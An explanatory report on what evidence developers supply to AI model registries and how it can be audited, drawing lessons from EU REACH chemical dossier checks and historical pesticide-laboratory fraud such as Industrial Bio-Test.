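# Evidence supplied by developers to AI model registries, and how to audit it

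## What a registry is and why it depends on the registrant's evidence

A registry is an official list on which companies must by law enter a product, a model or themselves, along with information about the entry. Governments keep registries of medicines, pesticides, food factories and the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The company that files is the registrant, and its dossier is all the evidence it files, including test results, arguments and supporting documents.

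An AI model registry applies the same device to AI models, often only to the largest, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. The registrant is normally the developer, the company that trained the model. Convergence Analysis, a research group that surveyed AI regulation in 2024, describes these registries as central government databases that typically require a filing before a model's public release. (Engineers also say "model registry" for the private database in which a company keeps versions of its own models. That is something else.)

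### What a filing is for

Some filings only identify the filer. A company register, for example, records a firm's legal name and an agent who can receive a lawsuit, so that people can find the firm when things go wrong. The EU's database of high-risk AI systems, which covers uses such as policing and education, does little more. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes it as primarily a contact directory.

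Other filings describe the product. For an AI model, that could mean its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the amount of text it was trained on, or its general design.

The most demanding filings require the registrant to prove something, usually that a product is safe enough to sell, as drug companies do with clinical trials. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how AI rules could move in that direction. Companies would begin by notifying the government of a planned training run. Later they would have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence on expected capabilities and risks, details of information security and plans for testing. Operators of nuclear plants already file "safety cases" of this sort.

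Real dossiers mix these purposes. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI file a Model Report. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), this report covers the model's architecture, training and capabilities, its "propensities" (what it tends to do), and the principles the developer intends it to follow. An auditor has to separate them because some errors are harder to find than others. A phone call is enough to find a wrong contact number, but finding a wrong parameter count takes access to the model or to the company's records. A wrong conclusion about safety can go undetected even when every number in the dossier is right.

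### Capability claims and safety claims

The most important statements in an AI dossier are capability claims and safety claims. A capability claim is about what a model can or cannot do, for instance that it solves 70% of the problems in a programming test, or that it cannot guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. A safety claim is a statement that a risk is low, that a safeguard works, or that the company followed a procedure it had promised to follow.

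The evidence for both comes largely from model evaluations, tests in which someone gives a model tasks and scores the results. McKernon and colleagues sort these evaluations into capability, safety, security and alignment. Security here means resistance to intruders who would steal or misuse the model, and alignment means how well the model's goals match those of its users.

A model's test score also depends on the tester. Elicitation is the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability during a test, through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time, and a half-hearted effort gives even a capable model a low score. One good demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something. Showing that it cannot is much harder, because it requires some assurance that nobody with better prompts or more patience would have succeeded. Regulators mostly care about claims of this second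 kind.

Partly because evaluations are immature, lawmakers have instead used a cruder measure, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once that total passes 10^25. (McKernon and colleagues loosely put the EU's figure around 10^26.) President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. New York's RAISE Act, whose registration portal opened in November 2026, also uses 10^26, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

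Compute is only a proxy for ability, and the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that it halves every eight or nine months. At that pace, an ability that once took 10^26 operations needs only 10^25 within about two and a half years, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Developers also count their own compute, so whether a company must file at all depends on a number it supplies before the registry holds any evidence about the model.

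### Why regulators leave the evidence to the company

The simplest reason a registry depends on the registrant's evidence is that nobody else has it. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) wrote that policymakers knew only what developers had chosen to tell them about generative models. Outsiders cannot see what a company is building or which safety tests it runs, and even its rivals have to guess. Registration makes disclosure compulsory, but the developer still writes it.

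Developers also hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies power to verify what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends this approach partly for that reason. It also supports the law as a way for the state to generate evidence first, because rules made too early may entrench bad policy and rules made too late may leave the public exposed.

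Cost is another reason for a registry to rely on the developer's evidence. Testing a large model is expensive, and it seems fair that the firm that profits from the model should pay for the testing, rather than the taxpayer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* adds that developers already assess risks when they plan a training run, so giving that assessment to a government costs them little more. McKernon and colleagues make it a design principle that a registry should mainly collect information that already exists.

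That principle has a drawback. If developers must file the results of whatever tests they run, they have nothing to file for tests they never run. A company that searches hard for dangerous abilities therefore ends up with a more alarming dossier than one that barely looks.

Registries have a central conflict of interest because the registrant writes the evidence on which the authority will judge it, and gains when that evidence is reassuring. McKernon and colleagues, who favour a light-touch registry, acknowledge several reasons developers might not report fully. Developers may avoid reporting to save time or to prevent further regulation. They also have a reason to keep descriptions of a model's architecture vague, since regulators will struggle to check them. Details of where training data came from can expose a company to lawsuits. Companies that do their own monitoring after release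 might "doctor or withhold information".

A developer's incentives vary with the audience. It may want customers to believe that its model is excellent at programming and regulators to believe that it is poor at breaking into computers, though the two skills overlap. These incentives can bias the evidence even if nobody lies, because someone has to decide when a team has looked long enough for a dangerous ability, and that person usually works for a company that has a launch date to meet.

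Models that a company uses only internally are the extreme case, because outsiders cannot even buy access to try them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would miss them, because developers would have to register a model only once they deploy it publicly.

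### Complete, accurate, adequate

A developer might file a dossier claiming that its new model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Any later check of that dossier addresses one of three questions.

A registry can check whether a filing is complete. For example, a developer may have left blank the field for the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. A clerk who has never used the model can spot this. Software can too, which is why regimes such as REACH, the EU's system for registering chemicals, can check every filing for completeness.

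A complete dossier can still be inaccurate. Suppose the developer now fills in the field, reporting that the model answered 4% of the questions in a virology test correctly. An outside laboratory repeats the test under the same conditions and gets 31%. The explanation could be fraud, a clerical error or a different version of the model. To discover the discrepancy, the laboratory had to repeat the test, which required the model, the questions and the original settings.

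Evidence is adequate if it supports the developer's conclusion. Suppose a developer accurately reports that its model failed all 200 attempts at a laboratory planning task, but the testers used only one style of prompt and gave the model no access to search or other tools. This does not show that the model "cannot help", because a determined user would do better. Better elicitation would narrow the gap between the evidence and the claim but not close it. Zero successes in 200 independent attempts is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, a user who tried a thousand times would succeed about fifteen times.

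Adequacy is the hardest of these to judge because it requires weighing an argument, with no record to check the dossier against. McKernon and colleagues argued in 2024 that the tools to demonstrate a model's safety did not exist. They said the available tests looked for specific, known threats, and warned of "safety-washing", in which the public mistakes passing these narrow tests for proof that the model is safe.

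### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, Hadfield and colleagues proposed national registries for models near or slightly above GPT-4's level. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would keep the models and data files themselves. Deceptive or inadequate disclosure would bring substantial penalties, and using an unregistered model would be illegal. The proposers were not opponents of the industry. Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, and co-author Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic.

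This registry was mainly for identifying and describing models. Only one of its four fields, "known capabilities", bears directly on danger, and what a registrant can report there depends heavily on which abilities it has looked for.

The 2024 proposal, by McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield with Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators, is much more detailed. A model would qualify if its training used at least 10^26 operations or 10^14 tokens (word fragments), or if it runs on at least 10^12 active parameters. Active parameters are those the model uses on a given input, which in some designs are a small share of the total. For models that specialise in dangerous fields such as biological sequences or cyberattacks, 10^23 operations would be enough.

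| Information | Hadfield and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is developing the model | Legal name, registration number, contacts, a unique name for each version |
| Size | Description | Total and average active parameters; total accurate to within 10% |
| Training compute | No separate field | Operations used, including later retraining and fine-tuning, accurate to within 10% |
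| Training data | Description | Number of tokens, accurate to within 5%, and types of data, but not sources or copyright status |
| Design | Training methods | General architecture, number and types of layers |
| Hardware | None | Total computing capacity; company premises or cloud |
| Openness and use | None | Licence, public access to weights, data and code; main purpose and major alternative uses |
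| Capabilities and risks | Known capabilities | Nature and results of any evaluations the developer has run |
| Security and monitoring | None | Measures protecting the model; what the developer monitors after release and what triggers a response |

Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. Related models could share an entry as a "family", and a new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded its most capable predecessor by, for example, 20% in size, compute or data. McKernon and colleagues recognized that companies would be tempted to put all their models in one family, so they would hold every model in a family to the requirements that the most capable one triggers.

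Even narrow numerical margins can cause problems. If the 10% tolerance also applied at the threshold, a developer whose model took 1.05 × 10^26 operations could report 0.95 × 10^26 and stay off the registry. Definitions matter as much, because a company that trained on 10 trillion different tokens and used half of them twice could honestly report either 10 or 15 trillion, a difference far larger than the 5% margin.

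The 2024 proposal requires no particular safety evaluation and sets no safety standard that a model must meet, on the grounds that the science is too young. It would add compulsory evaluations once better ones exist.

Two months earlier, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had raised a more basic difficulty in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. A modern AI product is a bundle of models and filters that the developer keeps changing. A registry might track those changes, they wrote, but it was unclear what it should store, "nor how the information could be verified". Verification was difficult even with full access to a model. Mathematical proofs about how a network will respond had worked for systems such as collision avoidance in drones, but became prohibitively complex for the largest models. How to verify a model's architecture or training procedure remained an open question. If the verifier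 lacked full access, a company could in principle use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement about a model without revealing the model, but they required too much computation for large systems. There was also no established way to confirm that customers were using the version an auditor had examined.

McKernon and colleagues explain thoroughly what a registry should store, but say much less about how to verify it. They would require a developer's reported training compute to fall within 10% of "an independent assessment of the value". They don't say who would make that assessment or what access to the developer's records the assessor would have.

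## How REACH dossiers are made and checked, and what the checks found

Since 2007, the EU has verified companies' evidence about their own products on a large scale under its chemicals law, REACH. Anyone who makes or imports a chemical in quantity must register it and supply safety data, a duty the law heads "no data, no market". The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) keeps the registry and checks a share of the dossiers. It has found gaps in most of the dossiers it has checked, but it mainly checks those it already suspects.

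### One solvent, three companies

Companies in Europe must register a substance under REACH if they make or import at least one tonne of it a year, but the data they must supply depends on the tonnage. ECHA's *How to act in dossier evaluation* (2022) describes four tonnage bands, each of which adds an annex of the law listing further required data. For example, if one company makes 2,000 tonnes of an industrial solvent a year, another imports 300 tonnes, and a small trader imports 20, all three must register, but they must supply different data.

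| Tonnes a year | Annexes that apply | Examples of what the highest annex adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Vapour pressure; short-term toxicity to aquatic invertebrates; whether microbes readily break the substance down |
| 10 to 100 | VII and VIII | Short-term toxicity to fish; a screening study for harm to reproduction |
| 100 to 1,000 | VII to IX | A 90-day toxicity study; harm to unborn young in one species; build-up in living tissue |
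| Over 1,000 | VII to X | Harm to unborn young in a second species; in some cases a cancer study |

The 20-tonne trader therefore needs no 90-day study, even though its solvent is the same as everyone else's. Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, much as training compute is a proxy for a model's ability. Registrants report their own tonnage.

At 10 tonnes or more, a registrant must also write a chemical safety report. If the solvent is hazardous, the registrant has to estimate how much of it people and wildlife will be exposed to, divide that by the level expected to do no harm, and show that the result is below 1.

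Companies registering the same substance file most of the evidence together. A lead registrant submits the shared part, and the others add details of their own product, such as its exact composition. Sharing reduces animal testing, because a company may not repeat a vertebrate study that another registrant already holds. It also makes every company responsible for evidence that the lead registrant filed. A company that disagrees with the shared data on some property can opt out and file its own.

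Much of the dossier consists of study summaries. ECHA wants these to be detailed enough for a reader to assess an experiment without the full study report, so its reviewers can work from the registrant's account of what the laboratory did. For the more demanding tests, in Annexes IX and X, the registrant must first send ECHA a testing proposal. If the test would use vertebrates, ECHA gives outsiders 45 days to submit existing data. ECHA can then accept, change or reject the proposal, so it sees the design of these studies before anyone knows the result.

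### Substitutes for a test

REACH treats tests on vertebrates as a last resort. A registrant may meet a requirement another way if it justifies the substitute, and should do so where possible. The law calls these substitutes adaptations, and they cause many of the problems found in later checks.

A waiver is a reason for not doing a test. Some waivers are simple. Registrants don't need to test whether microbes break down an inorganic substance, and they can't measure the water solubility of a chemical that catches fire in water. Others rest on the registrant's own estimates, for example that exposure will always stay well below the harmful level.

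Read-across means using results from a similar chemical in place of a missing study. The solvent's registrants may have no 90-day study of it but have one of a related chemical that the body breaks down into the same products. They can submit that study if they explain why the two chemicals should behave alike. It must also measure the same effects as the missing study and last about as long, or longer. A developer uses the same reasoning when it offers an earlier model's test results as evidence about its successor.

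Registrants can also use computer models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure, or make a "weight of evidence" argument, which combines two or more sources that would each not be enough alone.

### From filing to enforcement

ECHA checks every registration to see whether each required element is there. Article 20 of REACH, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 21 January 2021* (2021), excludes any assessment of "the quality or the adequacy" of the data at this stage. If something is missing, ECHA sets a deadline and rejects the registration if the company misses it. Otherwise the solvent gets a registration number and can go on sale. Since 2016 ECHA staff have also checked some parts by hand, including waivers and the identity of the substance, according to ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH* (2017), but a registration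 number still mainly shows that the dossier is complete.

Some dossiers later go through a compliance check under Article 41, in which ECHA's experts judge whether the evidence meets the legal requirements. ECHA decides which dossiers to check, when to check them, and whether to examine all or part of the evidence. The experts first establish what the substance is, because a toxicity study is hard to interpret without knowing what the laboratory tested. Within 12 months they must either close the check or draft a decision that lists the missing information. The draft goes to all the registrants concerned, but each must meet only the requests for its own tonnage band.

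Registrants have 30 days to comment on the draft, and in 2016, 84% of them did. Member states then have 30 days to propose changes. If ECHA receives a proposal, the draft goes to a committee of member states, which has 60 days to agree unanimously. If the committee fails to agree, the European Commission takes over, which can take years. Earlier, 216 cases had gone to the Commission in connection with a study of reproductive toxicity, and at the start of 2017 ECHA still expected most of them to come back to it as new testing proposals.

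The final decision sets a deadline that leaves time for the tests. After the deadline, ECHA examines the company's reply under Article 42. If the reply falls short, ECHA can find the company in breach, but only the member states can impose penalties. In 2016 ECHA sent them 33 statements of non-compliance and closed 37, some from earlier years, after companies had updated their dossiers. Another 65 remained unresolved at the end of the year.

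If a company submits an argument instead of running a required test, ECHA gives no opinion on whether the argument is good enough until the deadline in the final decision has passed.

### Who decides that a reply is inadequate

Esso Raffinage, a French oil refiner, took that risk. In July 2010 ECHA opened a compliance check on one of its substances, and in November 2012 it ordered Esso to submit a study of harm to unborn rabbits, along with other information, within a year. On the day of the deadline Esso sent documents instead. According to the General Court of the European Union (2018), Esso used them to argue that the rabbit study was neither necessary nor justified. ECHA was not convinced, and in April 2015 it wrote to the French environment ministry, saying that Esso had broken the law and asking the ministry to enforce the decision.

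Esso sued, and in 2018 the General Court annulled ECHA's letter. Germany appealed, with support from France and the Netherlands. It argued that the letter was only an opinion, and that national authorities decide what to do about a company in default. It also argued that ECHA did not need to evaluate documents it had never asked for. ECHA had ordered a rabbit study, and Esso had not delivered one. Germany warned that if companies could keep sending alternatives, the procedure would drag on while potentially dangerous substances stayed on the market. ECHA, which had lost in the General Court, sided with Esso in the appeal.

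The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the appeal, Germany v Esso Raffinage (C-471/18 P), in January 2021. It held that ECHA alone decides whether a reply complies with REACH, except in cases that pass to the Commission. ECHA's finding binds the national authority, which can choose only the kind and size of the penalty. But ECHA must examine any substitute a company sends, even after ordering a specific animal test. It must also put a finding of non-compliance through the full procedure, with comments from the company and a review by the member states, steps that ECHA had skipped in this case.

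The judges responded to the danger of endless delay by saying that the company must still do the test unless its substitute meets the legal conditions, and that ECHA can make a final finding that it does not. Ten and a half years after ECHA opened the check, the courts had settled who decides, but not whether Esso's documents could replace the rabbit study.

If a registry copies this division of labour and lets registrants respond to a test order with an argument instead of a test, it needs staff who can judge the argument, because national enforcers cannot do that work for it.

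### What ECHA's yearly figures count

Newspapers and consultants often misreport ECHA's results because the units are confusing. One check can cover several companies' registrations, and one decision can contain several requests for data. Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017), for instance, reported that 183 checks in 2016 produced 168 requests for information. ECHA counted 184 checks, of which 168 ended in a draft decision, and those drafts contained 805 requests.

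The table compares these numbers with those for 2017, from ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH* (2018), and for 2025, from *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*, a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group.

| Year | Checks completed | Draft decisions | Final decisions adopted that year | Requests in final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 184 | 168 (91%) | 152 | 597 |
| 2017 | 222 | 151 (68%) | 139 | 679 |
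| 2025 | 214 | – | 208 | – |

Most of these checks (156 of 184 in 2016 and 185 of 222 in 2017) concerned chemicals that ECHA had prioritised as potentially dangerous.

The 208 decisions and 214 checks of 2025 cover different dossiers, so dividing one by the other, which gives 97%, does not produce a failure rate. Comments and committee meetings take months, and in 2016 most final decisions began as drafts from the year before. A decision can also contain several requests for data. The average in 2017 was about five.

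In 2025 ECHA finished assessing companies' replies to its requests for 241 substances. According to CIRS Group, about 70% of companies had supplied what ECHA asked for, and ECHA referred the remaining 30% of cases to member states for enforcement. Follow-up had brought 92% of deficient items into compliance in 2016 and 85% in 2017, but the lower 2025 figure does not show that companies have become less cooperative. The earlier percentages count individual types of data, which the regime calls endpoints, whereas the 2025 figure seems to count whole cases. If a company receives five requests and has an independent 93% chance of satisfying each, it will satisfy all five only about 70% of the time.

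By the end of 2025, ECHA had checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of all those submitted. The legal minimum rose from 5% to 20% in 2019. Joint submission raises the percentage because one check can cover several registrations. The 214 checks in 2025 covered nearly 1,200 registrations of 196 substances, an average of five or six per check. Some checks are also "targeted" and examine only part of the evidence, so the 23.5% includes registrations that ECHA has only partly checked.

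Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* gives a running total of 15,500 registrations up to the end of 2024. The total therefore rose by only about 600 in a year when ECHA's checks covered nearly twice that many, presumably because ECHA had checked some of them before. The number of substances falls from 3,200 in Bergeson & Campbell's summary to 2,380 in CIRS Group's, probably because the lower figure leaves out low-tonnage chemicals.

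### Why these are not failure rates for the whole registry

From 2008 to 2010, ECHA chose some dossiers at random and others by computer screening or by hand. It checked 105 and adopted 12 decisions while its staff were still learning the job. After that it relied more and more on software that looks for likely gaps. Since 2014 it has concentrated on potentially dangerous chemicals to which many people or ecosystems may be exposed. For 2016 it scrutinised almost 290 candidate dossiers and picked about 130 to check. ECHA warned that the 91% for that year "merely reflects the effectiveness of the screening and selection of dossiers".

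Such figures reveal little about the dossiers ECHA has not checked. According to ECHA, by the end of 2017 it had checked 7.3% of the dossiers for chemicals above 1,000 tonnes and found at least one deficiency in 69% of those. The share of all dossiers in that band that were deficient could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if every unchecked dossier was sound, to about 98%, if every unchecked dossier was deficient. Narrowing that range requires a sample of dossiers that were not selected on suspicion.

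### The German screening

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and Environment Agency (UBA) set out to examine whole tonnage bands. UBA's *REACH Compliance* (2015) covered 1,932 dossiers for chemicals above 1,000 tonnes. Screening software checked each dossier for an accepted test for each type of data. It classed 58% of the dossiers as non-compliant because at least one type of data fell short, and 42% as "complex" because no type of data had clearly failed but at least one needed a closer look. Only one dossier passed on every type of data.

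The German chemical industry association, VCI (2015), called the criticism largely unjustified. It objected that companies had written these dossiers for the 2010 deadline, while ECHA's guidance was still being developed, but the institutes judged them by the 2014 guidance. It added that the filing software had changed, so information once entered as free text could now appear as an empty field. Its most serious complaint was that a company that had obeyed the law and avoided an animal test could be rated "complex" at best. The institutes conceded in their report that they had not separated formal mistakes from problems of substance. They also accepted a study only if the registrant had said that it followed a recognised guideline or something similar. That rule accounted for 19 to 27% of the non-compliant results, and some of those older studies may have been sound.

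The institutes later answered part of this criticism by examining the substitutes as well, first for chemicals above 1,000 tonnes and then for those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. For this second group, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, took all 2,053 lead and individual dossiers that companies had submitted by March 2017. They looked at eight types of data, four on human health and four on the environment, in three steps.

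First, they screened all the dossiers for accepted tests. On average, 24% of the entries (an entry is everything a dossier contains on one type of data) complied, 8% did not, and 67% remained open, mostly because the registrant had used a waiver or a substitute. Next, they drew 500 dossiers at random and checked those waivers and substitutes with a questionnaire. For read-across, which uses a study of a similar chemical, they asked whether the registrant had explained the similarity and whether the study was acceptable. Finally, they dealt with weight-of-evidence arguments and some other difficult cases.

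After all three steps, 45% of entries complied, 24% did not and 31% were still undecided. The averages hide large differences:

- **Toxicity to aquatic life and other wildlife** had the highest failure rate, 46%.
- **Damage to genes** (mutagenicity) failed in 32% of dossiers and passed in 57%.
- **Harm to reproduction** failed in only 9%, but 76% of these entries stayed undecided because reviewers would have had to work out whether the law required a further study. The low failure rate is no comfort.

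The 24% is a share of entries, but at least 46% of dossiers had a gap, because 46% failed on a single type of data. The 500 dossiers were drawn at random, so the sampling error on the 46% is about four percentage points either way. This is the best evidence available on how common gaps were in an entire band. It does not support the view that ECHA's 91% is typical, or the view that only a few dossiers have gaps.

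ECHA would still have reached a different result. Oertel and colleagues checked whether a substitute met the formal conditions but did not judge its scientific quality, so some of the entries they passed might fail a full compliance check. Some of the failures, however, were documentation faults that a company could fix without a new experiment.

Press coverage has mixed up the units here as well. Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non compliant* reported in 2018 that almost a third of 1,814 high-volume chemicals had failed a later stage of the German project. That is hard to reconcile with the 58% from the first screening. The one-third figure is probably an average over types of data, like the 24% for the smaller tonnage band.

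### Missing, weak and false evidence

"Non-compliant" covers very different problems. In some entries, the dossier has no suitable study, no substitute and no adequate excuse. The first German screening step caught roughly these cases, which made up 8% of entries in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band. Reviewers found the other two-thirds of the eventual failures only when they examined the waivers and substitutes.

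Registrants often gave weak justifications for not testing the chemical. They relied on a waiver or a substitute in 57% of entries, while accepted tests on the chemical itself covered only 12%. The most common alternative to testing was read-across, which uses data from a similar chemical. Reviewers accepted 61% of read-across arguments, rejected 17% and could not decide on 21%. Where they rejected one, the registrant had not adequately explained why the two chemicals were alike, or had borrowed a poor study. Reviewers could not decide on 48% of weight-of-evidence arguments. In a fifth of the environmental records, they could not tell which legal exception the company was invoking.

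The German project and ECHA's yearly figures do not measure how often registrants submit false data. Reviewers compared what registrants had written with what the law requires, but did not repeat the experiments. An invented result in a tidy summary could pass both the completeness check and the compliance check unless it contradicted something else in the file. So neither REACH's high failure rates nor the lack of fraud findings shows how common fraud is.

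Industry's best reply concerns the weak justifications. VCI agreed that authorities should punish companies that file empty or deliberately incomplete dossiers, but it objected that the institutes had treated legitimate alternatives to animal testing as defects, when expert review might have accepted them. Some of these disputes are plainly scientific. In 2016 the member states' committee could not agree whether to accept the alternatives in one case and passed it to the Commission, so a company can hardly be called careless for taking one side of such a question.

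But the reply does not cover everything, since a missing explanation is not a scientific disagreement. Companies also corrected most of the deficiencies once ECHA insisted, as the follow-up figures of 85 and 92% show. If most of the original gaps had been sound science that ECHA misunderstood, more companies would probably have won the argument, though some of the 85 and 92% may be companies that won it with a better justification and no new test.

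### Why gaps arise and why they last

The law's design is part of the reason. It discourages animal tests, encourages substitutes for them, and lets a chemical onto the market after a check that does not assess the quality of the evidence. A registrant with a weak argument for read-across can therefore sell its chemical for years before an expert reads the argument, if one ever does. Changes in ECHA's guidance and software explain some of the older gaps.

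When companies file jointly, the lead registrant assembles the evidence, and the others may lose interest once they have their registration. Food Packaging Forum, citing a 2021 ECHA report, notes that co-registrants have little incentive to keep contributing to updates. Filing alone does not seem to produce better dossiers. In 2025 ECHA checked 13 dossiers from companies that had left joint submissions to file alone, and almost all were non-compliant, although ECHA had singled these companies out for attention.

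Dossiers also go out of date. Registrants must update them when they learn something new about a hazard, when tonnage changes or when customers find new uses. In 2017 ECHA wrote that companies had never updated most dossiers. It later cited a 2019 finding that 55% of companies had no system for keeping dossiers current and 18% were in breach of the duty to update. A study that ECHA commissioned found that companies did not know they had to update, were unsure who was responsible, or lacked the resources, according to Hammon in *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry*.

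The problem has persisted. In June 2026 ECHA published a review of how REACH and the related law on labelling had worked from 2021 to 2025. According to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026), the review identified data quality and the lack of timely updates as challenges. The Transition Pathways Platform's *Five years on* (2026) notes that the review also found that dossiers had improved, but many substances still awaited full evaluation.

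Attention from the regulator prompts some registrants to update their dossiers even before a formal check. In 2016 ECHA wrote to the registrants of 270 substances that member states were looking at their chemicals, and within four months the registrants had updated 40% of the dossiers concerned. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, runs a voluntary programme in which companies reread their own filings. In 2024 they went through 2,514 dossiers and had updated, or planned to update, about 73% of them (Warmington, 2025, *CEFIC has issued its sixth progress report*). This suggests that companies often find something to change when they look, though not every update repairs a legal defect.

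### Britain's smaller registry

Britain left the EU's REACH system in 2021 and now runs its own version, regulated by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* records 13 completed compliance checks for the year, compared with ECHA's 214. Six of the 13 led to draft decisions, which together contained 17 requests for data. Another 19 checks were under way at the end of the year.

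Limited capacity is only part of the explanation, because most British dossiers contain little data to check. Companies that had registered under the EU system, and customers who used to buy from EU suppliers, still have time to supply it. HSE has therefore concentrated on chemicals that were new to the British registry. By the end of 2025 it had received 116 of these registrations, checked 51, and asked for more data on 11 of those 51 (22%).

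That rate is not comparable with ECHA's much worse one, because 40 of the 51 dossiers were in the lowest tonnage band, where the law requires the least evidence and there is the least room for gaps. HSE checked the smallest share of dossiers in the highest band, above 1,000 tonnes. In five years it had finished checking one of the six registrations it had received for new chemicals in that band.

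## Four other regimes in which companies test their own products

Checks like ECHA's, which never repeat an experiment, can miss fabricated data. Regulators of pesticides, household appliances and cars have all accepted filings that later proved to be fabricated, overly favorable or rigged. They then changed how they check filings, with mixed results.

### Industrial Bio-Test and the invented records

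A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must send safety studies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Companies often pay an outside laboratory to do the animal tests. In the early 1970s, the largest of these laboratories in the country was Industrial Bio-Test (IBT), near Chicago. *Faking It*, a 1983 magazine investigation by Schneider, cited estimates that IBT ran 35 to 40% of all US toxicology tests. A Justice Department investigator told Schneider that companies knew "this was the place to get the results they wanted".

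Two studies for the chemical company Chemagro show how IBT worked. Starting in April 1971, IBT was supposed to feed a new insecticide and a new herbicide to mice for eighteen months. It killed the mice after fourteen months and did not tell Chemagro until 1977. According to grand jury testimony, so many mice had died before then that a section head ordered 1,000 replacements, told a technician not to record them, and supplied a table showing almost no early deaths. Too few of the comparison mice survived to be useful, so a manager substituted a group from another company's study. Chemagro's plan required mice that had eaten a known carcinogen, but the substitutes had had one painted on their skin, so the manager simply converted the dose.

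A Canadian agency later became suspicious and asked IBT by letter for the complete mortality records. A technician testified that he spent at least 60% of his time over the next four or five months making up records that agreed with the table. IBT mailed them in December 1973, and the agency accepted the report.

Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators uncovered the fraud in 1976. In October 1983, a judge in Chicago found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud and false statements (EPA, 1983). By then, EPA had registered some pesticides using IBT's data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting.

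Estimates of how many IBT studies were invalid differ. IBT did about 22,000 toxicology studies. By Schneider's account, companies used more than 10,000 of them to register products in the US, and government pathologists classed nearly 2,000 as primary research and found the vast majority of those invalid. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an advocacy article based on the transcript of an EPA meeting, puts the invalid share at over 80%. In *Pesticide Safety* (2014), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave a much lower figure of several hundred studies that regulators had invalidated because of deliberate fraud.

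These figures may not conflict, because a study can be invalid without being fabricated. Some records were missing, and some work was too careless to use. EPA also treated a study as invalid if the company that had filed it chose not to audit it, according to what appears to be the agency's own summary of the review. The 80% is therefore best read as the share of studies that EPA could not rely on, and nobody knows how much IBT made up.

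### Good Laboratory Practice

FDA responded in 1978 with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). EPA followed in 1983 with rules for toxicology studies, and its *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989) extended them to nearly all research behind a pesticide registration.

GLP consists mostly of record-keeping rules that let an inspector reconstruct a study after it has ended. One named person, the study director, is responsible for the whole study, signs a written plan before it starts, and must document the reason for any later change. The laboratory must keep its raw data, meaning the original worksheets and notes. In FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987), the agency refused to accept a computer copy of handwritten notes as raw data, because the person typing them in may not understand them. Laboratories must also keep tissue slides, so that a second pathologist can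 check the first pathologist's findings. A quality assurance unit, whose members may not work on the study, inspects it while it is running. A determined forger can still cheat, but has to forge far more records, which inspectors can compare with everything else the laboratory keeps.

That assumes inspectors visit the laboratories, but from 2009 to 2013 EPA inspected only 51 to 80 a year, out of about 1,400 that had contributed to pesticide applications. At that rate, EPA would inspect the average laboratory about once every 20 years, whereas FDA aims for once every two years. The number of EPA inspectors fell from eight to four over the same period. GAO also found errors in the database EPA used to choose which laboratories to inspect, and 38 cases in which EPA and FDA had inspected the same laboratory in the same year.

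Another weakness was that most inspections took place after EPA had decided whether to register the pesticide. Over five years EPA did not refuse or revoke any registration because of a GLP inspection, although it made companies repeat some studies. In 2019 Congress allowed EPA to spend up to $500,000 a year of the industry's fees on these inspections. By comparison, the programme's whole budget in 2013 was $702,000.

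Fabrication still occurs, including at laboratories that test medical devices. In September 2024 FDA sent warning letters to two such laboratories in China. The following January its inspectors visited a third, Jiangsu Kerbio, and reviewed 63 studies whose reports included a signed statement that the quality unit had audited the raw data. According to FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), the laboratory had records of such audits for only three of them. One employee had apparently shaved three rabbits for one study at 17:19 and weighed three for another in the same minute. An inspector also watched staff fill in animal observations and weights going back more than three weeks.

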